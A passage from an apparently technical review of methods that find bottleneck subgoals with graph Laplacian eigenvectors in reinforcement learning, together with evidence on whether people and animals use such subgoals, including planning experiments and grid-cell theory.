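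Every pair of states has a weight above zero, so every state has an edge across the cut. The program therefore needs another rule to decide which states lie on the cut, but Kulkarni and colleagues don't give one. They also refer to the "second largest eigenvalue" of the normalised Laplacian, although the second smallest is the one that approximates the lowest NCut.

In a grid maze, the cut divided the squares into reasonable regions, with the subgoals between them. The second test used a four-room map in the 3D game *Doom*, which the agent saw in first person. Most of the subgoals there were at the room entrances, in the common area that joins the rooms.

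Kulkarni and colleagues call the candidates "often quite noisy" and attribute the noise to the random policy. In the *Doom* map, the quality of the subgoals sometimes varied a lot. The user also has to choose k in advance, which requires knowing roughly how many bottlenecks there are. The only evidence that the method finds bottlenecks is pictures. The paper does not report how many subgoals were doorways, and the agents never trained options to reach the subgoals.

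### Learning the eigenvector as a function

The similarity matrix still has a row for every sampled state. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018), in *The Laplacian in RL*, avoid the matrix by training a network that takes a state and returns d numbers, f₁(s) to f_d(s). They train it so that each output becomes an eigenvector, which they call an eigenfunction because it can assign a value to any state, including one in a continuous space.

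The method relies on the fact that eigenvectors minimize the differences between neighbouring states. The training program draws moves from s to s′ out of the agent's stored experience and lowers

G = ½ × average of Σₖ (fₖ(s) − fₖ(s′))²

The network could make G zero by giving every state the same value, so the program adds a penalty. The penalty is zero only if the average square of each output is 1 and the average product of any two different outputs is 0. This is called the graph-drawing objective because the same calculation draws a graph with connected nodes close together.

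For a single output, G is the ratio that Shi and Malik minimize. A random walk crosses each edge in proportion to its weight, so the average over moves replaces the sum over edges. In the seven-state graph, G is 0 for the constant pattern and 0.121 for the second eigenvector, equal to its eigenvalue. The lowest possible total for two outputs is therefore 0.121.

Wu and colleagues tested the method in a four-room grid of 152 squares, with the state given as an index, as coordinates or as a small image. In all three cases, the method came closer to the best possible value of G than two earlier methods by Machado and colleagues, which compute eigenvectors from a matrix of transitions or of learned successor vectors. Wu and colleagues then used the outputs to measure the distance to a goal and rewarded agents for reducing it, but they did not look for bottlenecks.

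### Why the outputs come out mixed

The graph-drawing objective G stays the same if the outputs are rotated, meaning that each is replaced by a mixture of all of them in a way that keeps the outputs independent and at the same scale. The network may therefore return any such mixture instead of the second eigenvector itself.

A network with two outputs for the seven-state graph may return the sum and difference of the constant and second eigenvectors, each divided by √2, instead of the eigenvectors themselves. The sum is 1.54 at states 1 and 2, 1.34 at 3, 0.71 at d, 0.07 at 4 and −0.13 at 5 and 6. Splitting it at zero separates 5 and 6 from the other states and misses the doorway. A sweep cut still works, because adding a constant doesn't change the order of the states.

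With three outputs, the order can change too. The table shows the second and third eigenvectors, each scaled so that its average square over a random walk is 1, and a mixture of 0.50 times the second plus 0.87 times the third.

| Pattern | 1 and 2 | 3 | d | 4 | 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second eigenvector | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 | −1.18 |
| Third eigenvector | 0.87 | −0.47 | −2.07 | −0.47 | 0.87 |
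| Mixture | 1.35 | 0.04 | −1.79 | −0.86 | 0.16 |

A sweep along the mixture puts states 5 and 6 before state 3, and its best split separates states 1 and 2 from the rest, with an NCut of 0.67 instead of 0.254. Grouping the states by all the outputs at once avoids the problem, as it does in the ring of rooms.

Mixtures of eigenvectors also make worse options. *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* (Gomez, Bowling and Machado, 2023) compared true eigenvectors with rotated ones in a large maze of rooms. The rotated ones had more peaks and valleys, scattered irregularly. An option that climbs a rotated eigenvector stops sooner, so the agent explores less.

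*Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing* (2021) proposes giving the outputs decreasing weights. In the seven-state graph, weights of 2 and 1 give a weighted total of 0.121 for the constant followed by the second eigenvector, and 0.181 for their sum and difference. With decreasing weights, the true eigenvectors in the right order are the only minimum, as long as the outputs exactly meet the conditions on their squares and products.

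A network trained with a penalty never quite meets the constraints. Shrinking an output always lowers G, and the penalty counteracts this only once the output is too small. With a penalty strength of 2, the second eigenvector of the seven-state graph settles at an average square of 0.97. Gomez and colleagues argue that this is why training with the decreasing weights can still end in a mixture. The best penalty strength also differed between mazes, and earlier work had found it by comparing the outputs with the true eigenvectors, which an agent in a new task doesn't have.

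### The augmented Lagrangian objective

Gomez and colleagues drop the weights and make the conditions one-sided, so each output has to be independent only of the outputs before it. When the program corrects an overlap between the first two outputs, it changes only the second. The first output therefore settles on the smoothest pattern, the constant. The second settles on the smoothest pattern independent of the constant, which is the second eigenvector, and so on. The outputs all train at the same time, but the result is the same as finding them one after another.

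They also remove the shrinkage by adding a multiplier for each condition, a number that keeps changing until the outputs satisfy the condition. Once training settles, the multiplier for each output's size equals −2 times that output's eigenvalue, so for the second eigenvector of the seven-state graph it would be −0.24. The agent therefore learns λ₂ and λ₃ without further work, and a large ratio between them helps to distinguish a doorway from a corridor.

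This combination of multipliers and a penalty is called an "augmented Lagrangian". Gomez and colleagues prove that the ordered eigenvectors are the only stable end point if the penalty strength is above 2 and no eigenvalue is repeated.

The objective was tested in 12 grid mazes, with a million random moves in each. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when a learned eigenvector matches the true one. With coordinates as input, the average similarity was above 0.99 in 11 mazes. The objective with decreasing weights scored between 0.30 and 0.38 in the two smallest mazes and about 0.8 in the two largest.

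The exception was a symmetric four-room maze, where the new objective scored 0.84. The maze's second eigenvalue, 0.054, occurs twice, as in the ring of four identical rooms, so the low score doesn't mean the network learned something useless.

With images as input, the new objective recovered the eigenvectors in only 6 of the 12 mazes. The average similarity was above 0.9 in four of the others and about 0.6 in the worst, where some runs succeeded and others collapsed to a constant output.

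An agent could use such a network to look for bottlenecks without a graph. It would sort its stored states by the second output and try different thresholds. At each threshold, it would compute the share of moves starting on each side that cross to the other, and add the two shares to estimate the NCut. The images at either end of the crossing moves would be the candidate bottlenecks. Gomez and colleagues measured only how accurate the eigenvectors and eigenvalues were, and the larger systems built on their objective use the outputs in other ways.

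### The eigenvector of what the agent has seen

These tests used data from the whole maze because each episode started in a random place. Klissarov and Machado (2023), in *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration*, point out that random starts let the agent see the whole task without having to explore. An agent that always starts in the same room learns the eigenvector of only the part it has visited, and its network's outputs for other places are extrapolations.

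Suppose an agent in the seven-state graph knows the left triangle and has stepped onto the doorway d a few times, but has always turned back. In its data, d is a dead end attached to state 3. The second eigenvalue of this partial graph is 0.771, and the eigenvector is 1 at d, 0.23 at 3 and −0.42 at 1 and 2. The agent can't recognise d as a bottleneck because the region behind it is missing from the data.

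The same eigenvector can still help the agent reach the right triangle, because an option that climbs its values leads to d, and a single move from d may take the agent into that triangle. Once the agent has explored both triangles, λ₂ falls to 0.121, the value at d becomes 0, and the same kind of option leads to a far corner.

Machado and colleagues (2023) call this process the representation-driven option discovery cycle. The agent collects moves, learns a representation from them and turns it into a reward. It then learns a policy to earn this reward and sets where the resulting option starts and stops. The new option lets it collect moves from places it rarely reached before, and the cycle repeats.

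Jinnai and colleagues published an example in 2020 in which a ball moves through a continuous maze. At first, an agent moving at random struggled to get through some narrow passages. The first option took it to the edge of the region it had visited. In the next round, the agent chose at random between this option and single moves, and it reached areas beyond the passages.

This method, deep covering options, repeatedly uses a learned eigenfunction to find a rarely visited region and adds an option that ends there. Heading for these regions gets the agent through bottlenecks, but the method never identifies the bottlenecks themselves.

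The cycle also changes the eigenvector the agent is trying to learn, because an agent with options passes through doorways more often than a random walker. The changing target makes learning harder. Ahmed, Bhargav and Ghasemi showed in 2025 that a related objective converges if the policy changes slowly enough, and found that accuracy drops if it doesn't.

### Deep Laplacian options

Klissarov and Machado implemented the whole cycle with neural networks in 2023. Their agent learns several eigenfunctions with the decreasing-weights objective, trains an option to climb each one, and learns the task at the same time. Options from an exact eigenvector stop at a peak, but small errors in a network can create false peaks, so these options instead stop with probability 1/10 at each step. The agent uses the options only when it explores.

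In tests with image input, including nine rooms and a maze, this agent did at least as well as agents rewarded for visiting unfamiliar states. Its lead was largest in the maze. When the start and goal moved partway through another test and most of the hallways closed, the agent adapted faster than the others. It was also the only one to earn rewards consistently in two 3D navigation tasks.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it scored 2,500 points within a few million steps. A well-known method that rewards an agent for unfamiliar images needed up to 200 million steps to pass that score, but then kept improving.

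The agent follows eigenfunctions without a separate step for finding bottlenecks, but some of its options still cross them. In a task where the agent had to fetch a key, the first eigenfunction led it to pick up the key and then go back the way it came. Picking up the key is the same kind of bottleneck as in McGovern and Barto's video game example.

### Planning with a learned Laplacian

*Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) uses the eigenvectors to plan. Its program, ALPS, learns from recorded data instead of exploring, which avoids the sampling problem if the recordings cover the task. It learns the eigenfunctions with the augmented Lagrangian objective and rescales them as Wang and colleagues do, so that distances reflect a random walker's travel time.

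The program then groups the recorded states into clusters with k-means and links two clusters if the data contain a move between them. To reach a goal, the agent finds the shortest route through the clusters and heads for the centre of the next one. It simulates many short action sequences with a learned model and picks the one that brings it closest to that centre. Once it enters that cluster, it heads for the next centre.

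The subgoals are therefore the middles of regions, as in the work of Tomar and colleagues. Clusters tend to meet at bottlenecks, so the planned routes pass through them, but the program never uses a doorway as a subgoal.

The main tests used simulated robots in mazes from the OGBench benchmark. The table compares the success rates of ALPS, a version that uses the same low-level planner without clusters, and the best of six methods that learn without a model. The "stitch" recordings contain only short journeys, and the "explore" recordings contain very noisy movements.

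| Task | No clusters | ALPS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 29% | 93% | 91% |
| The same, "stitch" data | 11% | 95% | 67% |
| The same, "explore" data | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Humanoid robot, large maze | 3% | 56% | 49% |

The subgoals make a large difference in these long tasks. In small mazes with a simple moving point, they added only 3 or 4 percentage points, because the distances alone guided the planner well. ALPS had its largest lead over other methods when the agent had to combine short journeys in a "giant" maze, where the four-legged robot succeeded in 92% of attempts, against 2% for the best other method.

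Two of ALPS's failures come from limits of the graph itself. Some mazes contain teleporters that can drop the agent in a place it can't leave. The learning objective averages the two directions of every move, so it places a teleporter's entrance close to its exit, and the planner keeps heading for the teleporter. On one of these tasks, ALPS succeeded in 13% of attempts and the best other method in 44%.

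The other failure involved a robot arm that moves cubes. ALPS succeeded in 68% of attempts with one cube and 2% with two. The eigenfunctions describe the positions of all objects together, so the same arm movement lies in a different region whenever a cube the arm isn't handling is in a different place. The number of joint states grows in the same way when agents are added to a team.

### Options on Atari

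Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tested the cycle on ten Atari games that are hard because rewards are rare or come long after the actions that earn them. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns five eigenfunctions besides the constant one, again with the augmented Lagrangian objective. It trains ten options, one to climb and one to descend each eigenfunction. Unlike the 2023 agent, it also learns how much reward each option leads to, and uses this to choose between options and single actions.

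The smoothest pattern in a video game may have nothing to do with the player. In *Freeway*, where the player crosses a road, the first eigenfunction tracked the two slowest cars, so an option rewarded for increasing it would earn its reward whatever the agent did. Wayfarer therefore also trains its network to predict, from two images a few steps apart, which action the agent took at the start. This favours features that the agent controls, and with this added training the first eigenfunction tracked the player's position on the road.

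Each agent trained on 200 million frames. These are typical scores for five of the ten games:

| Game | Human | Rainbow | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,753 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 |
| *Private Eye* | 69,571 | 100 | 39,990 | 40,468 |
| *Venture* | 1,188 | 0 | 0 | 1,625 |
| *Beam Rider* | 16,927 | 17,143 | 33,864 | 5,168 |
| *Skiing* | −4,337 | −14,734 | −29,924 | −29,730 |

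Wayfarer shares the components of Rainbow, an agent without options. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and practises inside it. Wayfarer's gains are largest in games where the agent has to travel far before it earns any reward. In *Skiing*, Wayfarer scored worse than random play, and no agent had a positive score in *Pitfall!*. The published Rainbow runs used slightly easier game settings, so the comparison may understate Wayfarer's lead.

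To isolate the effect of the options, Lintunen and Machado ran Wayfarer without them for 100 million frames. The full agent's median human-normalized score was 2.5 times that of the version without options, and its mean was 1.2 times as high. A version that used options only to explore was competitive in the games hardest to explore but did worse overall, so some of the benefit came from learning the options' values. They ran each version three times per game.

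The options covered long distances. In *Private Eye*, after 6% of training, a single option from the smoothest eigenfunction reached a gun the player needs, which takes about 600 correct single actions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, options from the first room also worked in rooms the agent had not yet entered, where they went down ladders and avoided skulls. The agent tended to prefer options in newly discovered rooms and single actions in familiar ones.

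Wayfarer has no step that locates a bottleneck, and its options end at random after five decisions on average. Lintunen and Machado examined which parts of the screen affect the eigenfunctions most. In three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, these included keys, doors and laser gates, which control movement between parts of the game. They suggest that the options "may traverse" such bottlenecks, but they did not measure how often this happens or test an agent that stops at them.

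## Do people and animals use these states as subgoals?

Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied whether people and animals use bottleneck states as subgoals. There is good evidence that people notice where the weakly connected parts of a task meet, more mixed evidence that they plan routes through these places, and little evidence that the brain finds them by computing an eigenvector.

### Noticing where regions meet

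Schapiro, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Neural representations of events arise from temporal community structure*, showed people a stream of about 1,400 abstract images. It contained 15 different images, ordered by walks on a graph with one node per image. The graph has three groups of five nodes. In each group, three nodes connect to all the other members. The other two connect to those three, and each also connects to one node in a neighbouring group. Every node therefore has four neighbours, and a random walk moves to each one with probability 1/4. The participants never saw the graph and only had to judge whether each image was rotated from its usual position.

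Participants asked to mark natural breaks in the stream tended to mark the moves from one group to another. These moves are no less likely than any others, so the breaks do not fit psychologists' usual explanation, which was surprise. The groups show up only over longer stretches. The probability of going from one image to another in exactly two steps is 3/16 if both are among the three fully connected members of a group, but 0 if they are on either side of a boundary, because they then have no neighbour in common.

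To notice the groups, a learner must therefore combine several steps, as the successor representation M does. *Humans parsimoniously represent auditory sequences by pruning and completing the underlying network* argues that people do this because their estimates of transition probabilities are slightly inaccurate. The groups appear when the learner gives up some accuracy for a simpler representation. A perfect record of single steps would not show them, and a very poor one would show nothing. The paper shows that Hebbian learning, which strengthens links between things that occur together, could produce this bias with a minor change. People may therefore notice boundaries without computing an eigenvector.

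The second eigenvector is not unique for this graph. The four smallest eigenvalues of I − T are 0, 0.108, 0.108 and 0.841, so the second eigenvalue occurs twice, as it does in the ring of four rooms. The gap after the third eigenvalue correctly indicates three groups, but splitting any one eigenvector of the repeated eigenvalue at zero gives only two sides, whereas people marked the boundaries between three groups.

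*Facilitating open-science with realistic fMRI simulation* describes how Schapiro's group also scanned people's brains as they watched such sequences, with each image on screen for one second. In the hippocampus, two images from the same group produced more similar activity patterns than two images from different groups. Stachenfeld and colleagues computed M for the same graph and found the same pattern in its rows. Two states have similar rows in M whenever they have similar futures, so this match supports a predictive representation in the hippocampus, but it provides little evidence about eigenvectors.

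A later study, *Neural Activity Differentiates Novel and Learned Event Boundaries*, recorded electrical activity at the scalp of 32 people. The average correlation between activity patterns was 0.35 for images from the same group and 0.29 for images on either side of a learned boundary (p = 0.02). When the experimenters manipulated the sequence to create a new boundary, the correlation across it was 0.31, which did not differ reliably from 0.35. Group structure therefore has a measurable but small effect on the brain's response.

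People can also use a bottleneck after learning a graph piece by piece. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, taught 40 people the layout of a town with ten locations. The participants never saw a map. They practised for 40 to 55 minutes, picking out the three neighbours of one location on each trial. The town had two halves of five locations, joined by a single edge. Every location had three neighbours and appeared about equally often, so participants could not identify the bottleneck from any single location alone.

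The participants then chose a site for a bus stop, which they could jump to from anywhere during later deliveries. After adjusting for chance, they chose one of the two locations at the bottleneck 4.4 times as often as the others. They knew from the instructions that a good site would save steps, so the experiment shows that people can find a bottleneck when they have a reason to look for one, but not that they would plan through it without being prompted.

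### When is a subgoal worth having?

Solway and colleagues also worked out which subgoals an agent should have. They assumed the agent faces many tasks on one graph, here every shortest-path journey between two states. A candidate hierarchy divides the graph into connected regions and gives the agent one option for each exit from each region. The agent must then choose which action or option to take at each point of each journey, and which action each option takes in each state. A hierarchy's score is the share of all possible combinations of these choices that produce the shortest route for every journey, and the optimal hierarchy has the highest score.

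In the seven-state graph without options, going from state 1 to state 6 requires choosing among two moves at 1, three at 3, two at d and three at 4, so one combination of choices in 36 is right. If the graph is divided between 3 and d, the agent has two moves at state 1 and an option that leads to d. At d it has two moves and an option that leads back to 3, and at 4 it has three moves. One combination in 27 is then right, so the route is easier to find by chance. The option's own policy has 12 possible combinations of moves, but the agent has to get it right only once, because every journey out of the left triangle uses it.

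The options also add a choice to journeys that don't need them. Going from 1 to 2 meant picking one of two choices, and now it means picking one of three. Over all 42 journeys, the options do more harm than good. About one setting in 10³⁵ solves every journey without options, compared with about one in 10³⁸ with them. The triangles are too small to be worth dividing, which is consistent with the NCut limit of 0.05 that Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto used.

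In larger regions, more journeys share the path to the exit, and the balance changes. A region with few exits also needs few options, so the best divisions tend to be those a normalised cut finds. For four rooms, the optimal hierarchy divides the graph at the doorways. For the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three posts, it makes three regions, one for each position of the largest disk. In a four-room simulation, an agent with options for reaching the doorways learned a route much faster than one without options, while an agent with options that led into corners learned much more slowly. Eigenoptions in an empty room also lead to corners, but the four-room simulation tested a single journey, not exploration.

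Solway and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring hierarchy also minimises the geometric mean of the number of random attempts the agent needs to solve a task or subtask, and gives the shortest description, in bits, of all the solutions. They present this as a justification for methods that look for bottlenecks, which are much faster than searching every division of a graph. But they note that the two approaches won't always agree. In the four rooms, for example, the optimal hierarchy sometimes also set apart a single square near the centre of a room, depending on which of several equally short routes the calculation used.

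### Do people plan through them?

Solway and colleagues ran three further experiments to look for bottlenecks in people's plans. In one, ten people made deliveries in a town of 19 locations, one of which joined the town's two halves. On some trials they had to click on all the locations along a shortest route, in any order, or on any single one. They strongly tended to click on the bottleneck first. The participants saw a map from time to time, so the experiment tested how they used the bottleneck, not whether they could discover it.

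Another 21 people learned the same town and then had to say, for various pairs of locations A and B, whether they would pass a third location, C, on the way. They were right 98% of the time. They answered faster when C was the bottleneck than when it was another location, whether the correct answer was yes or no. People would answer this way if they first worked out which half of the town each location is in and then filled in the steps.

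In the last experiment, 35 people solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Some had two solutions of equal length, one crossing a single boundary between the three regions and the other crossing two. Seventeen people took the route with one crossing more often, seven took the other more often, and the remaining 11 showed no preference.

These experiments used small samples and a few graphs with an obvious bottleneck, where nearly every theory predicts the same subgoals. Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, account for the results of Schapiro and Solway and their colleagues with a different model, in which a person assumes that the task contains hidden clusters and infers them from experience. States in one cluster are likely to have many connections with each other and similar rewards, and a journey is likely to start and end in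 the same cluster.

Clusters can greatly reduce the time and memory needed for planning. Tomov and colleagues calculate that in a graph with a billion states, a planner with a well-built hierarchy of nine levels needs about 19 units of time and memory to find its first steps, compared with a billion without the hierarchy. However, the planner may take a detour because it ignores a direct edge that the higher level leaves out.

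In eight experiments, people's clusters did not depend on the graph alone. The journeys people practised affected the routes they later chose, even when the graph favoured no particular division. The resulting clusters could help or hinder them on new journeys. People also expected similar rewards within a cluster, and rewards alone could lead them to form clusters. An eigenvector of a task graph with equal edge weights cannot reproduce these effects, because the graph contains neither journeys nor rewards. If each edge were weighted by how often a person made that move, the eigenvector would reflect practice, but it would reflect rewards only through their effect on the person's moves.

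### Which obstacles people notice

To test whether bottlenecks explain how people plan, researchers have to compare them with other explanations on the same data. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) did this in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, using mazes of 11 by 11 squares. Each maze had a cross-shaped wall in the middle, and the first 12 mazes also had seven other obstacles. Participants moved a dot to a goal, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. In other versions, the obstacles disappeared once the dot moved, participants had to recall where an obstacle had been, or they had to uncover obstacles with the mouse while planning. The planning experiments included 825 people.

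Ho and colleagues proposed that people plan with a simplified version of the maze that leaves out irrelevant obstacles, a process they call value-guided construal. The value of a simplified version is how well its plan works in the real maze, minus a penalty for each obstacle it includes. It is therefore worth including an obstacle that blocks a tempting shortcut, even if it lies far from the route the person ends up taking, but not one that no sensible route comes near.

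Ho and colleagues' rival predictor based on bottlenecks uses the second eigenvector. They took the squares with values nearest zero as bottlenecks, kept only those that a shortest route might visit, and scored each obstacle by its distance to the closest one. If people use bottlenecks as subgoals, they should be more aware of obstacles near those squares. The paper describes the vector as the one with the "second largest eigenvalue" of D − W, the same mistake as in the work of Kulkarni and colleagues. Its explanation of the vector fits only the second smallest eigenvalue, so the error is probably in the wording. If the program made the same error, the predictor was not a fair test of bottlenecks.

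They fitted one statistical model with all the predictors, then removed each in turn and measured the change in the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The AIC rises when a model fits worse and includes a penalty for every predictor. A large rise after a removal means that the predictor provided information the others lacked. The four "critical" mazes had obstacles that mattered but lay far from the best route.

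| Measure | Value-guided construal | Distance to bottleneck | Distance to route |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mazes, awareness | 499 | 69 | 1,080 |
| First mazes, awareness right after planning | 204 | 96 | 244 |
| First mazes, time spent viewing an obstacle | 175 | 113 | 0 |
| Critical mazes, recall accuracy | 112 | −1 | 6 |
| Critical mazes, awareness | 484 | 13 | 72 |
| Critical mazes, time spent viewing an obstacle | 249 | 1 | 19 |

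In the first mazes, the bottleneck predictor contributed independently, and people were more aware of obstacles close to a bottleneck. In the critical mazes, it contributed almost nothing. Removing value-guided construal caused the largest or second-largest rise on every measure. Competing predictors based on searching through sequences of moves, or on the successor representation for a maze without obstacles, contributed less, and did so less consistently.

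This result is evidence against bottlenecks as the main explanation of what people attend to, but it is only indirect evidence about subgoals. Value-guided construal also predicts attention to the obstacles that form a bottleneck, because people have to steer between them, so both predictors can explain the same attention. Ho and colleagues say the two ideas are compatible, since a person could simplify a maze and then choose a bottleneck in the simplified version as a subgoal.

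### Which subgoals people choose

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, asked people directly about their subgoals. They drew 30 graphs at random from 1,676 suitable graphs with eight states each, so most did not divide neatly into two halves like the graphs in earlier experiments. Each of 806 people learned one graph by making 60 short journeys on it. The states stood in a circle in random order, so distance on the screen did not show distance in the graph. During a journey, people saw only the connections of their current state, but every four journeys they could look at all the connections.

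Afterwards the participants planned ten journeys, naming for each a place they would visit on the way and, later, the place they would set as a subgoal. At the end they chose one state for instant teleportation. The subgoals they named matched their behaviour to some extent. On journeys with several equally short routes, they had passed through the subgoal they later named 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% if they had picked a shortest route at random.

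Correa and colleagues propose that a good subgoal reduces the work of planning without making the journey much longer. If a planner tries every sequence of moves and has three choices at each step, a six-step journey requires checking 3⁶ = 729 sequences. If it first plans three steps to a subgoal halfway and then three more to the goal, it checks only 27 + 27 = 54. The subgoal should therefore lie on a shortest route and divide it into manageable parts. The value of a subgoal is minus the sum of the steps taken and the planning time, averaged over all journeys, so it also depends on how the person searches.

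They compared versions of this theory for different search methods with the models of Solway et al. and Tomov et al., and with simple measures of the graph. One of these measures used the second eigenvector and gave the highest scores to states whose values were nearest zero. The paper calls this measure "QCut", but it is unrelated to the maximum-flow calculation in Q-Cut. The table shows how much each predictor improved on random guessing, as a likelihood-ratio statistic.

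| Predictor | Subgoal | Place on the way | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, repeated search to greater depths | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, search outwards from the start | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Model of Solway and colleagues | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Model of Tomov and colleagues | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| Number of past visits | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
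| Number of edges | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
| Second eigenvector | 1,504 | 1,236 | 1 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Betweenness, the share of shortest routes that pass through a state, predicted people's choices best on all three questions, and also when people had to choose among equally short routes. The second eigenvector was the weakest of the three graph measures and did no better than guessing on the teleportation question.

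The eigenvector did worse than the table suggests. Its average effect on the first two questions was slightly negative (−0.14 and −0.19), so people were a little less likely to choose the states with values nearest zero. Its improvement over guessing must come mostly from differences between people, which the statistical model also allowed for.

The reason may be that the eigenvector describes a random walker, while people who plan do not wander at random. Correa and colleagues prove a mathematical link between the eigenvector measure and the random-walk version of their theory, which was also a poor predictor. Stopping at a subgoal never shortens a random walker's expected journey, but it can save a systematic planner most of the work.

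Two features of the test limit what we can conclude about the eigenvector. It picked the states with eigenvector values nearest zero instead of using a sweep cut, and that rule goes wrong when regions differ in size. Its eight-state graphs also leave little room for separate regions. For the model of Solway and colleagues, Correa and colleagues had to exclude the undivided graph from the candidates wherever they could, presumably because it would often have scored best, as it does in the seven-state graph. In a building with large rooms, the eigenvector and betweenness would often identify the same doorways.

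The participants also read a hint on each journey that setting subgoals might help. The hint probably had little effect on which subgoals they chose, but the study can't show how often people use subgoals without being prompted. It is also unclear how people could estimate betweenness, since calculating it exactly requires the shortest routes between all pairs of states. They could more easily count their visits to each state, but when the experimenters added one-step journeys to even out the visits, the counts predicted the choices less well.

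### Grid cells and the eigenvectors of M

Third, Stachenfeld and colleagues propose that place cells encode M and grid cells encode its eigenvectors. Place cells, in the hippocampus, each fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each fire in many places, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor.

In their theory, each place cell stands for one state, and its firing rate is the expected discounted number of visits to that state, starting from the animal's current position. A cell for state 3 of the seven-state graph, with γ = 0.9, would fire at a rate of 3.07 in state 3, 2.51 in state 1 and 1.88 in the doorway d. States 1 and d are both one step away, but the cell fires more in state 1 because it is in the same room. Recordings from animals fit this theory. Place fields, the areas where a cell fires,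 become distorted around barriers. On a track that an animal always runs in the same direction, they stretch backwards, towards where the animal is coming from.

The theory fits the evidence on rewards less well. M predicts larger place fields near a reward, because the animal spends more time there. Hollup and colleagues had rats swim around a ring to a hidden platform. More fields lay near the platform than elsewhere, as M predicts, but they were about the same size as the others.

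The eigenvectors of M depend on the shape of the enclosure, and so do the firing patterns of grid cells. In square boxes, the grids of different animals line up with the walls in the same way. In round boxes, their orientation varies much more, as the theory predicts, since a circle has no preferred direction. In a trapezoid, the left and right halves of a grid differ more than in a square, as do those of the simulated eigenvectors. In a hairpin maze, a corridor that folds back and forth, the grid breaks up into separate fields that often repeat in every other arm. Many of the simulated eigenvectors have this pattern too.

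Another comparison comes from an enclosure with two compartments. At first, grid cells fired in the same pattern in both. After several days, the patterns in the two compartments were less similar and had become one grid that covered both. Stachenfeld and colleagues reproduced this by starting with the eigenvectors of a single compartment and letting the model learn how the compartments connect. They had to build the starting point into the simulation, so the change over time fits the theory but isn't a strong test of it.

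The grid cell lattice is a problem for the theory. In an empty rectangular room, each eigenvector is roughly a wave along the length multiplied by a wave along the width. If the room is twice as long as it is wide, a pattern with one half-wave in each direction is also twice as long as it is wide. Eigenvectors can therefore have different scales in the two directions, but recorded grid cells have about the same spacing in all directions unless the environment changes.

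Dordek and colleagues found a way to remove this mismatch. They computed principal components, which are closely related to the eigenvectors of M, from simulated place cells. The components also had unequal scales in rectangular rooms. When they required the values to be zero or positive, as firing rates are, and no longer required the components to be orthogonal, the scales became equal and the patterns more hexagonal. Stachenfeld and colleagues conclude that grid cells may still represent a compressed version of M, with extra constraints. But Dordek's simulated place cells were simple bumps of activity, not columns of M, so a grid-like pattern alone is not evidence for the successor representation.

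Even if the theory is right, it has little bearing on the second eigenvector. In a square room, that eigenvector changes sign only once, from one side of the room to the other, so it doesn't form a lattice. The patterns that resemble grid cells come from later eigenvectors, which vary over shorter distances. Cells also can't fire at negative rates, so a firing rate can't directly represent a sign. To represent which side of a doorway a state is on, the brain would need two cells with opposite patterns, or one cell whose firing rate can rise above or fall below a baseline.

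Studies of damage to the entorhinal cortex connect it to planning more directly. Animals with such damage navigate worse and their hippocampal cells fire in a less orderly sequence, but they can still recognise locations. Stachenfeld and colleagues "speculate" from this that grid cells help with planning in stages. However, the damage removes every signal from the region, so these studies can't show that losing an eigenvector caused the deficits, or that an undamaged animal heads for a doorway as a subgoal.
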